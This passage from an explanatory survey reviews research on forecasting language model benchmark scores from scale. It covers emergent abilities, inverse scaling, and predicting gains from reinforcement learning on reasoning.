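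A direct law still needs small models that can do part of the test. Krajewski's team left out runs that scored less than 5 points above chance, because the results were too noisy, and found that forecasts became reliable only above a minimum amount of compute, which varied from test to test. When the team trained models on C4 alone, scores on general questions still followed the law, but scores on code and mathematics stayed near chance.

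### When small models score near chance

Multiple-choice tests are hard to forecast partly because the score depends on the wrong answers as well as the right one. Researchers score each question by taking the probability the model gives to the correct answer, comparing it with the probabilities of the other listed answers, and marking the question right if the correct answer is the most probable. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) studied five families of models on twelve such tests and found that the relationship between the result and the model's scale gets weaker with each step.

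An invented example shows how this can happen. The question asks for the capital of Australia, and each row gives the probability a model assigns to each answer.

| | Canberra | Sydney | Melbourne | Perth | Canberra's share of the four | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model | 0.020 | 0.010 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 50 per cent | Right |
| Larger model | 0.040 | 0.060 | 0.005 | 0.005 | 36 per cent | Wrong |

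The larger model gives the correct answer twice the probability, so its loss on that answer falls from 3.91 to 3.22. But it has also learned to connect Australia with Sydney, and it gets the question wrong. To forecast the score, a developer would have to predict how the probability of each wrong answer changes with scale.

Marin forecasts the Delphi models' benchmark scores from measures that improve smoothly even while scores stay near chance, which Marin reports they do below about 10²¹ operations. For multiple-choice tests, the project uses the probabilities a model gives to the choices, and for tests with written answers it uses the loss on those answers. It fits a scaling law to these measures and then converts them into scores with an S-shaped curve.

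Marin has used this method to forecast results on MMLU, HumanEval and GSM8K. Its description of the largest model gives an error only for the loss forecast. The accuracy of that forecast is not evidence that the benchmark forecasts were equally good.

*Hinted Scaling Laws* (2026) describes another way to forecast from models that score near zero. The researchers give each model different amounts of help with the problems. Accuracy rises smoothly with help, even for models that can solve almost nothing alone. They fit one equation to compute and help together, then set the help to zero to predict a larger model's score. A curve fitted to the same models' unaided scores predicted too high a score. The method relies on help and scale having similar effects on accuracy, which developers would have to check for each new kind of test.

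### Borrowing other developers' models

Marin's small models score too close to chance to show where scores begin to climb, so the project fits its second curve to models from other developers. Researchers call a law fitted to existing models an observational scaling law. Fitting one costs little because other developers have already paid for the training. The available models also cover a wide range of ability. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) mentions one version that uses public models' scores on many benchmarks to estimate a few underlying abilities, and then relates those abilities to compute.

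The drawback is that outside models are trained on different data. As the CoQA example shows, the link between loss and score can change with the data, so a curve that fits other companies' models may be wrong for the developer's own. Even with similar data, a single loss value may not be enough to predict scores. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* cites earlier evidence that models with nearly identical loss can have quite different scores. *Capacity-Aware Mixture Law Enables Efficient LLM Data Optimization* (2026), a paper on choosing training data, reports that fitting scores to losses accurately takes more than 200 separate validation sets.

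Hu, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, trained a small neural network to forecast benchmark scores, using 144 of the public DataDecide runs, each with scores on 66 tests. For a new run, the network uses the scores from the first 20 per cent of training and the probabilities that the model assigns to 256,000 pieces of text to predict the scores for the rest of the run. Its predictions were off by 1.99 percentage points on average, compared with 3.56 for the usual S-shaped curves. The comparison favoured the curves, because Hu's team gave them, but not the network, the actual loss from later in the run.

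When Hu and colleagues gave a version of the network only the average probability instead of the separate values, it did worse on all ten main tests. On eight of them, it was also less accurate than a version given past scores but no probabilities. This supports the team's argument that averaging discards useful information.

The network's uncertainty estimates were also fairly accurate, with 77.6 per cent of results falling inside intervals meant to contain 80 per cent. It correctly predicted which of two training set-ups would do better 76.6 per cent of the time, compared with about 64 per cent for the curves. But the developer has to complete a fifth of the run before the network can make a forecast, so it could help a developer decide whether to stop a run early, but not whether to start one.

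*Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* has the more modest aim of ranking existing models without running the test. The researchers show each model an expert's written solution and measure how highly it ranks each of the expert's tokens. In a post on this work, Arkil Patel reports that the resulting ranking had an average correlation of 0.81 with the true ranking on reasoning tests, compared with 0.36 for a ranking by loss. A correlation of 1 would be a perfect match. The method can help a developer choose among trained models, but it cannot predict a model's score before training.

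### Why the studies disagree

Lourie's team describes score forecasts as unreliable, and Krajewski's presents them as accurate. Much of the difference comes from what each study measured.

| Study | What it tested | Distance from the fitted data | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Six groups of programming problems | At least 1,000 times the compute | Close for all but the easiest group, according to OpenAI |
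| Gadre and colleagues | Average of 17 tests | 20 times the compute | Off by 0.05 to 2.9 per cent of the error rate |
| Lourie and colleagues | 46 tests, one at a time | No forecast | 18 improve smoothly |
| Krajewski and colleagues | Twelve tests, one at a time | Up to 6.7 times the compute | Off by 0.5 to 5.6 points |
| Hu and colleagues | 66 tests, one at a time | Last 80 per cent of the same run | Off by 2.0 points on average |

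Lourie and colleagues counted the tests on which scores followed a straight line after a simple transformation of the loss. They did not measure forecast errors. They classed a test with a sharp S-shaped rise as irregular, because such a curve is hard to extend from its flat part. Krajewski's team used an S-shaped equation and left out runs that scored near chance, so their equation could fit some tests that Lourie's team would have called irregular.

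The choice of tests also affects how predictable scores appear. Lourie's 46 tests include many from BIG-bench, a collection of specialised tasks, and Krajewski's team acknowledges that scores on such tasks can jump or fall with scale. That team used twelve popular tests of general knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and code. Gadre's team kept only tests on which a model with 154 million parameters scored at least 10 points above chance. This rule is legitimate for forecasting because a developer can apply it before a large run, but it excludes tests of abilities that appear only in larger models.

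Krajewski's team chose its equation after noticing in preliminary work that the data points lay close to a line. Keeping the largest runs out of the fit was a useful check, but the runs already existed, so this was not a preregistered forecast.

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in setup. Krajewski's models shared one architecture and, in the main experiments, one mix of training text. Lourie and colleagues compared results from two research groups that used several of the same tests and training sets but differed in details such as model design and question format. As loss fell, CommonsenseQA scores improved steadily in one group's models but rose and fell in the other's. One group had offered fewer answer choices. Both studies could be right, since scores may be predictable within one setup even if the same curve does not apply to another.

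A trend can also be hard to see when the models tested have similar losses. In the same comparison, scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, seemed unrelated to loss among one group's models. The trend was clearer among the other group's models, whose losses varied more. BoolQ was the only one of Hu's ten main tests on which the learned forecaster was not the most accurate method.

The reported errors are also hard to compare. Krajewski's forecast for HellaSwag missed by 3 points, which is 3.7 per cent of a score near 80 per cent but about 15 per cent of the error rate, the measure that Gadre's team used. Gadre's forecasts for the same test did much worse, missing by 26 to 82 per cent, but they extrapolated further. Nobody has yet published a large set of preregistered forecasts for single tests with all the misses included, so it is unclear how often a developer's forecast would succeed.

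Most of the tests are also fairly easy by current standards. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* points out that researchers had not tried the earlier scaling laws on graduate-level science or olympiad programming.

### The spread after post-training

A forecast of a base model's scores may be a poor guide to its scores after post-training. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* uses about 7,000 models from 2022 to 2026, most of them post-trained, to estimate the scores that developers can reach with a given amount of pre-training compute. For each of six benchmarks, the researchers fitted an S-shaped curve that 98 per cent of models should fall below. At 10²⁴ operations, the curves are at 83 per cent for IFEval, a test of following instructions; 54 per cent for the hardest problems in MATH, a collection of mathematics problems;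 and 42 per cent for GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions.

Base models are close to this ceiling on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, but far below it on mathematics and following instructions. The MMLU-Pro result agrees with OpenAI's finding that GPT-4 did equally well on multiple-choice exam questions, on average, before and after RLHF. A forecast of the base model's score may therefore be accurate enough for the finished model on a test of knowledge, but much too low on a test of mathematics.

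To see whether the ceilings last, the researchers fitted them to models from one period and checked them against models from the next. On four of the six benchmarks, the share of newer models below the ceiling was within 2 percentage points of the intended 98 per cent. Across all six, a constant ceiling that ignored compute was off by 3.6 points on average, compared with 2.2 for the S-shaped curve, so knowing the compute helped only moderately. The results show that a ceiling can remain accurate as methods change. However, the researchers checked the curves only within the range of compute covered by the older models, so it is still unclear whether a ceiling can predict the scores of larger models.

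For models with 13 billion parameters, the estimated ceiling on the hard MATH problems kept rising, from 3 per cent at the start of the data to 94 per cent at the end, while the ceiling on MMLU-Pro rose from 15 to 52 per cent. A forecast of the later MATH score based only on model size and the early models' results would have been about 90 points too low. Most of the rise in the MATH ceiling came from better training methods and data.

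## Do some abilities appear without warning?

On some tests, small models score no better than guessing, while larger models of the same kind do well. Researchers call the abilities behind these jumps emergent. A developer who has only the small models can't tell from their scores when larger models will start to improve, or whether they will. Some of the suddenness is due to how researchers score answers, but some jumps remain under more gradual measures. In a few cases, researchers have worked out where a jump occurs using models trained with about a quarter of the compute needed to reach it.

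### Flat lines and sudden rises

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. The paper collects dozens of examples from earlier work, including an arithmetic test with three-digit addition and subtraction and two-digit multiplication. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on this test until training compute reached about 2 × 10²² operations, in a model with 13 billion parameters, and then the score rose sharply. Google's LaMDA models made a similar jump at about 10²³ operations and 68 billion parameters. The size at which an ability appears therefore depends on more than the task, and Wei and colleagues expected better training data to lower that size.

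A score that stays flat as models grow can also mislead experts. The largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers suggested that the architecture or the next-token objective might be the cause, and proposed training a model that reads text in both directions. Google later got above chance with PaLM, which kept the same basic architecture and objective but had 540 billion parameters and used about eight times as much compute as GPT-3.

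### How scoring can produce a jump

In 2023, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that most of these jumps come from all-or-nothing scoring. Suppose an answer is ten tokens long, the model gets each token right with probability p, and errors are independent. The whole answer is then right with probability p¹⁰.

| Chance of getting each token right | Average number of wrong tokens | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
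|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5 | 0.1 per cent |
| 0.70 | 3 | 3 per cent |
| 0.80 | 2 | 11 per cent |
| 0.90 | 1 | 35 per cent |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 60 per cent |

Suppose an answer has ten parts and counts as correct only if every part is right. Raising a model's accuracy on each part from 0.50 to 0.70 removes an average of two errors per answer but hardly changes the score, while raising it from 0.80 to 0.95 removes fewer errors and adds 49 points. A short test can hide the early progress completely, because a model with a 0.1 per cent chance of getting each answer right would score zero on a 100-question test about nine times in ten.

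Schaeffer's team tested this on four GPT-3 models, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. Accuracy appeared to jump when answers were four or five digits long. When the team scored the same outputs by how many tokens would have to change to make each answer correct, the models improved smoothly with size. When the team added more test questions, even the smallest model's accuracy was above zero.

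Schaeffer and colleagues also looked at the emergent abilities that researchers had identified in BIG-bench. More than 92 per cent appeared under two all-or-nothing scores, exact match and multiple-choice accuracy. By choosing a strict enough score, the team could make image networks seem to gain abilities suddenly too.

This is good evidence that scoring can produce a jump, but weaker evidence that it produces every jump. The team acknowledges that errors in real answers are not independent. The largest GPT-3 model in the experiment had 26 times as many parameters as the next largest, so the results couldn't show how performance changed between those two sizes.

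### What the scoring argument leaves open

If scoring is the cause, a developer can sometimes undo its effect by taking the logarithm of the pass rate, as OpenAI did for HumanEval, because the logarithm of p¹⁰ is 10 × log p. But people who use a model usually need the whole answer to be right, since one wrong digit makes a sum wrong and one wrong token can stop a program from running. If a model's success rate on a task goes from 0.1 to 35 per cent, its users have gained something new, even if the chance of getting each token right rose gradually.

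The developer also has to find the gradual measure before the large run. Schaeffer's team chose tasks already known for their jumps and rescored outputs from existing models. For a new ability, the developer would have to think of testing for it, write questions with known answers, find a measure that improves steadily in small models, and work out how that measure relates to success. Wei and colleagues found that the loss on six BIG-bench tasks improved while scores stayed near chance, but they couldn't use this to predict when the scores would rise.

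Schaeffer told Stanford's AI institute, HAI, that there was no evidence that in large models "the whole is greater than the sum of its parts". Quanta Magazine reported that other scientists thought the work did not fully dispel the idea of emergence. Later experiments support those scientists, at least for some tests.

### Thresholds in the loss

Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, looked for jumps in test scores as loss fell, instead of as models grew. They trained models with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters on the same mix of English and Chinese text, and tested copies saved about every 43 billion tokens. On eight of twelve tests, scores rose steadily as the loss fell. On the other four, all three models scored at chance until their loss fell to about 2.2, then began to improve. These four were the exam-question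 collections MMLU and C-Eval (which is in Chinese), and English and Chinese versions of the GSM8K arithmetic problems.

To check whether all-or-nothing scoring caused the jumps, the team measured the probability that the models gave to the correct choice on the exam questions. This probability can change gradually, but it also stayed at chance until the loss reached about 2.2. The scoring therefore doesn't explain the jump on those two tests, though it could still explain the one in arithmetic.

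The Brier score, another gradual measure, did improve earlier. It adds up the squared errors in the probabilities for all the choices, so lower is better. On a four-choice question, a model that is always certain of a randomly chosen answer averages 1.5, while one that gives each choice a probability of 25 per cent scores 0.75. A model can therefore halve its Brier score by becoming less certain, without learning any of the answers. Du and colleagues' models scored no better than 0.75 before the threshold. Because a smooth improvement in the Brier score does not necessarily mean progress on the task, this weakens one of Schaeffer's results, in which the jumps in LaMDA's scores disappeared under that measure.

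Developers can forecast loss well, so if they knew the threshold, they could estimate roughly when a planned model should begin to improve. But Du's team found the threshold by training models that crossed it, and a developer with only higher-loss models would have seen flat scores on all four tests. The value of 2.2 also applies only to that mix of text and that tokenizer.

### The same recipe with different results

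Most studies of scaling train one model at each size. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) trained hundreds of small models at each size, varying only the random seed. The models learned to add numbers with up to 35 digits and were then tested on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs did either well or badly on the longer sums, with few in between.

This can produce jumps. Suppose that 10 per cent of runs succeed at one size, 40 per cent at the next and 80 per cent at the largest. The success rate rises steadily, but a developer who trains one model at each size sees only whether each one succeeds. The first success would come at the smallest size 10 per cent of the time, at the middle size 36 per cent and at the largest 43 per cent. In the remaining 11 per cent of cases, all three models would fail. Zhao's team kept the data and hyperparameters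 the same and found that accuracy jumped for some seeds and rose in nearly a straight line for others.

The two groups remained when the team scored each answer by the loss on its worst token, a measure that can change gradually. There was also a real minimum size. Successful runs first appeared, quite abruptly, when the network had three layers or each layer had two attention heads. The typical run succeeded only in larger networks, so a developer who did only one run at each size could easily overestimate the minimum.

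Repeating the full training of a large language model hundreds of times would cost too much. Zhao and colleagues instead took two of Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models, reset the last attention layer and the output layer to random values, and continued training on news articles mixed with MMLU questions. They did this 80 times for each mix. When MMLU questions made up 5 per cent of the mix, most versions of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored near zero because they did not answer in the required format. At 10 per cent, some still scored near zero, while others scored at least 25 per cent, the score expected from guessing. The versions also split into two groups by their loss on the answers. With the same mix, the 1.5-billion-parameter model consistently scored at or above about the level of guessing.

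The jump therefore came partly from learning to answer multiple-choice questions in the right form, which is much less alarming than suddenly gaining knowledge in 57 subjects. The experiment used small, partly reset models, so it is unclear how often full-size training runs divide in this way. If they do, a forecast for a single expensive run would have to give a probability of success as well as an expected score.

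### Forecasting a jump by fine-tuning

Snell, Wallace and colleagues (2024), in *Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning*, found a way to get information from models that score at chance. Fine-tuning a model on examples of a task can let it do the task at a higher loss than it otherwise could. The more examples the team used, the weaker the models that began to improve. The team fitted this relationship with

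E(D) = k × (log D)^α + C

where D is the number of fine-tuning examples, E is the loss at which scores begin to rise, and k, α and C are fitted constants. To forecast when a model would begin to improve without fine-tuning, the team set D to the handful of examples in an ordinary prompt.

The fit used only saved copies of a 3-billion-parameter OpenLLaMA model, nearly all of which scored at chance on the four tests. The team compared its forecasts with the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter models, which did improve. All four forecasts were within 0.1 of the correct loss. The team also left out the best of the small models to measure how early it could have made a successful forecast. For MMLU, it could have done so using models trained with 4.3 times less compute than the first model to improve. The figure was 3.9 for GSM8K, 2.3 for CoLA (a test of judging whether sentences are grammatical),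 and 1.9 for CommonsenseQA.

An error of 0.1 in loss is substantial. By the scaling law the team used for Meta's Llama 2 models, reducing the loss by 0.15 requires increasing the model's size from 70 billion to about 325 billion parameters. The larger OpenLLaMA models also already existed, so the forecasts were not preregistered. Still, a rough warning is much more useful than a flat performance curve, and the method correctly predicted which of two training datasets would lead to earlier improvement on MMLU.

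The team also made a forecast it could not check. The largest Llama 2 model solved 0.16 per cent of APPS, a set of difficult programming problems. The team estimated that models trained on the same data would begin to improve on APPS at about 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion.

Snell and colleagues note that they could predict an ability only about four times the compute ahead, far short of the thousandfold that OpenAI managed on HumanEval problems that small models could already sometimes solve. Snell's method also requires a developer to name the ability in advance and collect examples of it. The team expects fine-tuning to be less effective for tasks that combine many skills, such as those AI agents perform.

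### When larger models do worse

Scores on a task can also fall as models grow, even though the models' loss keeps improving. This is called inverse scaling. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) describes a contest to find such tasks, which drew 99 entries and awarded 11 prizes.

One winner was Hindsight Neglect. The prompt describes ten bets and states whether each was a good decision. In the last question, David has a 94 per cent chance of losing 50 dollars and a 6 per cent chance of winning 5. He plays and wins 5 dollars. On average the bet loses him

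0.94 × 50 − 0.06 × 5 = 46.70 dollars

so the correct answer is that he made the wrong decision. But in the ten examples, every good bet happened to win and every bad one happened to lose. A model could get all of them right by looking only at the result, and that rule gives the wrong answer about David.

The smallest models answered roughly at random. At about 10²² operations, accuracy fell below chance, apparently because larger models could pick up the misleading pattern. A developer would have expected from these results that a still larger model would do even worse. OpenAI found that GPT-4 reversed the trend, and gave this as its example of a capability that remains hard to predict. It is unclear whether OpenAI had applied RLHF to the version it tested, so size may not be the only reason for the change.

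Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, made a cleaner comparison with four PaLM models. The table gives the models' accuracy, in per cent, on three of the winning tasks. In Sig Figs, the model must round a number to a given number of significant figures, and the wrong choice rounds to decimal places instead. Redefine gives a familiar symbol a new meaning, such as setting π to 462.

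| Task | 1 billion parameters | 8 billion | 62 billion | 540 billion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight Neglect | 46.7 | 20.0 | 44.8 | 88.3 |
| Sig Figs | 40.8 | 37.8 | 26.8 | 59.9 |
| Redefine | 71.5 | 64.7 | 56.7 | 44.1 |

Each model is about eight times the size of the one before. On Hindsight Neglect, a straight line through the first two scores would reach zero before 62 billion parameters, but the actual score at that size was 44.8. A developer could not have assumed from this that falling scores on other tasks would also recover. Scores on Sig Figs and Redefine both fell across the first three models, but only Sig Figs then recovered, and nothing in the first three results shows which one would. Of the eleven winning tasks, six recovered at the largest size, four kept getting worse, and one improved throughout.

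The power laws and S-shaped curves that developers fit to scores either only rise or only fall, so they cannot match scores that fall and then rise. A more flexible equation could fit all four points once they are known, but the small models' scores would still give no information about where the turn comes. McKenzie and colleagues found the opposite pattern on a task about ignoring instructions inserted into a prompt, where performance improved with scale and then got worse.

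Wei's team speculates that the recoveries occur because each task contains an easier one that leads to the wrong answer, such as judging a bet by its result. On this account, small models can do neither task, medium-sized models can do only the easier one, and large models can do the intended one. This fits the results for Hindsight Neglect but doesn't predict the size at which a model will move from one stage to the next. The trend also depends on the prompt. When the team added an example with its reasoning written out, PaLM's scores on Hindsight Neglect rose steadily, from 54.9 to 56.5, 90.8 and 97.1 per cent.

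The contest rewarded people for finding inverse scaling, so its results don't show how common inverse scaling is. But irregular trends also occur in ordinary tests. Lourie and colleagues found smooth improvement on only 18 of 46.

*Is Capability a Liability?* (2026) reports that more capable models make worse forecasts in some settings, and that this pattern persists in the most advanced models tested. The paper attributes it to overconfidence in particular outcomes. The choice of score can reverse the trend. On the same outputs, more capable models did better under the Brier score but worse under a rule that is applied to the whole range of values a model considers possible.

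## Can gains from reinforcement learning on reasoning be forecast?

Developers can often forecast a model's performance later in a reinforcement learning run from its earlier results, as long as they test it on the kind of problem it is training on. Forecasts for other tasks are less reliable. Training on the same mathematics problems can make one model better at planning and another worse.

These forecasts have become more valuable as reinforcement learning uses more compute. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (Khatri, Madaan and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model from DeepSeek, used 100,000 GPU-hours of reinforcement learning (one GPU-hour is one processor running for an hour). That was only 3.75 per cent of the model's pre-training compute, but OpenAI increased its reinforcement learning compute more than tenfold from o1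 to its successor, o3.

### One step of training

In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model writes several answers to the same problem, and a program checks each one. Training then makes the answers that score above the group's average more probable and the others less probable.

A common method, GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), gives each answer a score called its advantage:

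advantage = (reward − group average) / group standard deviation

Suppose a model answers a problem four times and only one answer is right. If a right answer gets a reward of 1 and a wrong one 0, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43. The right answer's advantage is 0.75 / 0.43, or 1.73, and each wrong answer's is −0.25 / 0.43, or −0.58.

| Right answers out of four | Advantage of each right answer | Advantage of each wrong answer |
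|---|---|---|
| 0 | none | 0 |
| 1 | 1.73 | −0.58 |
| 2 | 1.00 | −1.00 |
| 3 | 0.58 | −1.73 |
| 4 | 0 | none |

A rare success has a larger effect than a common one. The update raises or lowers the probability of every token in an answer according to that answer's advantage, within a limit on the size of each update. Because all the tokens share the same advantage, the update also reinforces a mistaken step if the final answer is right.

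In the main experiments by Khatri and colleagues, each update used 16 answers to each of 48 problems, with up to about 12,000 tokens of reasoning per answer. Generating the answers took most of the computing power. It used 64 of the 80 processors in a typical run, and updating the model used the other 16.

### A curve with a ceiling

Khatri and colleagues, a team from Meta and several universities, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours on finding a recipe whose results they could forecast. They called it ScaleRL. They fitted the model's pass rate with an S-shaped curve:

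R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning, R₀ is the pass rate before it starts, and A is the ceiling that the pass rate approaches. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises.

For the team's largest run, on a model with 8 billion parameters, the fit gave A = 0.645, B = 1.70 and C_mid = 10,909 GPU-hours. The model's average success rate on the problems should therefore level off at 64.5 per cent.

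| GPU-hours | Share of the total gain |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 21 per cent |
| 10,909 | 50 per cent |
| 25,000 | 80 per cent |
| 50,000 | 93 per cent |
| 100,000 | 98 per cent |

The team fitted the curve to results from the first 50,000 GPU-hours, leaving out a short unsteady period at the start, and extended it to 100,000. The later results closely followed the curve.

This was an easier test than the doubling of compute suggests. Under the fitted curve, the pass rate could rise by at most about 3 percentage points in the second half of the run, whatever the starting score, so a forecast of no further improvement would also have been close. The team's run on Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture-of-experts model, was a somewhat harder test. The team fitted that curve to 16,000 GPU-hours and extended it to 45,000. The pass rate could rise by up to about 6 points over that stretch, and the results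 again stayed close to the forecast.

The estimated ceiling depended heavily on the choice of equation. A power law fitted to the 8-billion-parameter run from 1,500 to 50,000 GPU-hours gave a ceiling of 1.00, a perfect score. Starting the fit at 5,000 hours lowered the ceiling to 0.74. The S-shaped curve gave 0.645 from both starting points, and the pass rate did level off near 0.65. Khatri and colleagues chose the S-shape mainly because it fitted better, and did not derive it from a theory of training.

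These forecasts cover only the rest of the same run. The team held out 1,000 of about 53,000 mathematics problems from training and measured the pass rate on them. The curve for one model doesn't predict another model's ceiling or scores on a different kind of test. In the largest run, scores on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, also rose steadily. But in runs with smaller batches, benchmark scores stopped improving early while the pass rate on held-out problems was still rising.

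### Finding the recipe by trial

Khatri and colleagues wanted the curve mainly for comparing methods, because a method that does better early in training can have a lower ceiling. Allowing longer answers, for example, slowed early progress but raised the ceiling. With a limit of about 14,000 tokens, the fitted curve reached 79 per cent of its total gain after 5,000 GPU-hours and had a ceiling of 0.610. With a limit of 32,000, it reached 18 per cent by then and had a ceiling of 0.645. A developer who compared the two after 5,000 GPU-hours without fitting curves would probably have chosen the shorter limit, despite its lower ceiling.

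The team started from a method similar to GRPO and changed one feature at a time, usually in runs of 3,500 to 4,000 GPU-hours. It generally kept whichever option had the higher ceiling.

One of the largest improvements came from more precise arithmetic. The processors that write answers and the ones that update the model use different software, so they calculate slightly different probabilities for the same token. The update depends on the ratio of these probabilities, which small rounding errors can distort. The company MiniMax had found that the mismatch was worst in the model's final layer. When Khatri's team used 32-bit numbers there, the estimated ceiling rose from 0.52 to 0.61.

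After combining the best options, the team removed them one at a time in runs of 16,000 GPU-hours. This time, going back to lower precision made little difference to the 8-billion-parameter model. Nearly all the variants had ceilings within 0.02 of one another, about as much as repeated runs of the same recipe could differ. They differed mostly in how quickly they approached the ceiling. The benefit of a change therefore depended on the rest of the recipe, so a developer could not simply add the 0.09 gain from higher precision to a forecast for another recipe. The team kept higher precision because it helped with other training methods and with Scout.

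The forecasts also apply only to runs that remain stable. The team's starting method broke down after about 3,500 GPU-hours, and a version of DeepSeek's recipe did so after about 6,000. In both cases, too many answers were being cut off at the length limit. When 10 to 15 per cent were cut off, performance typically fell and did not recover on its own. Another method, GSPO, sometimes failed in the middle of a run. Restarting from an earlier checkpoint worked for the smaller model but not for Scout, and the team found no bug that would explain the failures. The equation for the curve does not account for such failures, so a developer has to watch for warning signs such as a growing share of cut-off answers.

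### Forecasts across model sizes

Tan, Geng and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, tried to forecast the gains of a large model from those of smaller ones. They trained models from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 series, with 0.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on about 50,000 mathematics problems. They measured the error rate L, the share of 500 held-out problems that a model got wrong, and found that it followed

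log L = −k(N) × log C + E(N)

where N is the number of parameters, C is compute, k(N) is the slope of the line on logarithmic axes and E(N) is its height. Larger models had steeper slopes, but the increase slowed as the models grew:

k(N) = K_max / (1 + N₀ / N)

The team fitted this equation to models with up to 32 billion parameters and used it to predict the slope for the 72-billion-parameter model. For base models, the fit gave K_max = 0.152 and N₀ = 17.4 billion.

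| Parameters | Slope from the fit | Cut in errors from ten times the compute |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion | 0.004 | 1 per cent |
| 7 billion | 0.044 | 10 per cent |
| 32 billion | 0.098 | 20 per cent |
| 72 billion (forecast) | 0.122 | 25 per cent |

The predicted slope for the largest model was close to the measured one. The equation implies that even an infinitely large model would cut its errors by only about 30 per cent for each tenfold increase in compute. It gives no formula for E(N), so a developer would still need another way to estimate the large model's actual score.

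When Tan and colleagues repeated the experiment on Meta's Llama 3 models, the same kind of equation fitted well, but with different constants. For models already trained to follow instructions, the fits imply that ten times the compute would cut errors by about 21 per cent in the largest Qwen model and 14 per cent in the largest Llama model. A developer would therefore need to fit the equation to smaller models from the same family.

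With the total amount of training fixed, repeating a smaller set of problems up to 25 times gave about the same final error rate as using more problems. At 100 repetitions, the model began to overfit. A forecast based on the total amount of training can therefore remain accurate when problems are scarce, as long as they are not repeated too many times.

Developers would like to estimate the gain before reinforcement learning begins. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that models with lower pre-training loss consistently scored higher after a given amount of reinforcement learning. This relationship became more consistent as the amount increased, and it was closer than the relationship between pre-training loss and scores before reinforcement learning. Similarly, *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* reports that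 the best scores developers can reach after post-training are more predictable than the scores of base models. In the first paper, the ceiling was harder to estimate because only the runs with a 20-million-parameter model went on long enough to determine it. In those runs, the ceiling could also be predicted from pre-training loss.

### A straight line or a ceiling

Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (April 2026) described a simpler pattern in the training of its Muse Spark model. The pass rate on the training problems rose linearly with the logarithm of the number of reinforcement learning steps, as did the chance of solving a problem at least once in 16 attempts. Accuracy on held-out problems also rose smoothly. Meta called the gains predictable but gave no equation and did not mention any forecast made in advance.

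A law of this kind has the form

R(C) = R₀ + b × log(C / C_ref)

where b and C_ref are fitted constants, so each doubling of compute adds the same number of points. This can't continue indefinitely. If a model scored 46 per cent and gained 6.6 points per doubling, for example, it would reach 100 per cent after about eight more doublings.

The middle of an S-shaped curve is nearly straight, so both laws can fit the same early results. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, compared the laws in two training runs with a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model, one on 48,000 mathematics problems and the other with 5,000 coding problems added. They fitted both laws to the first 200 steps, then continued training to step 350, which nearly doubled the compute.

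The laws fit the first 200 steps about equally well. After that, the run on mathematics alone stayed closer to the straight line, while the run with added code levelled off, as the S-shaped curve predicted. A developer at step 200 could not have told from the quality of the fits which law to use.

Forecasts for mathematics tests and for the average of five tests were reliable up to about twice the compute. Forecasts for LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, and ACPBench, a test of planning, were less reliable. As with the benchmark forecasts for base models, the average was smoother than some of the individual tests. Khatri's and Tan's main forecasts were for problems drawn from the training collection, where results are easier to predict than on a different kind of task.

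Short runs also give unreliable estimates of the ceiling. For LiveCodeBench in the run with added code, the fitted ceiling was 48.5 per cent when Cheng and colleagues measured compute in GPU-hours and 38.0 per cent when they counted training steps. The model had already reached 36.7 per cent by step 200, so the first estimate would justify much more training and the second hardly any. Khatri's estimates were much more stable because the largest run had gone well past the halfway point of its gains.

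### Gains and losses on other tasks

Cheng and colleagues also trained Gemma 3, a 12-billion-parameter model from Google, on the same 48,000 mathematics problems. The table shows some of the scores, in per cent, before and after 200 steps of training.

| Test | Qwen before | Qwen after | Gemma before | Gemma after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH500 (mathematics) | 75.5 | 87.4 | 80.9 | 82.9 |
| ACPBench (planning) | 54.3 | 66.1 | 69.3 | 65.0 |
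| CodeContests (programming) | 21.0 | 23.6 | 24.4 | 21.0 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 50.0 | 63.5 | 76.5 | 68.1 |
| ToolUse (calling outside programs) | 30.9 | 22.7 | 43.3 | 52.6 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 66.2 | 59.6 | 69.3 | 68.1 |
| WildGuardTest (deciding what to refuse) | 74.0 | 66.3 | 77.1 | 75.9 |

Scores on eight of the 14 tests outside mathematics moved in opposite directions in the Qwen and Gemma models, so a developer who used Qwen's results to forecast Gemma's would have been wrong on most of the tests. The comparison does not show that the model family caused the difference, because the Qwen model was a base model and the Gemma model had already been through post-training.

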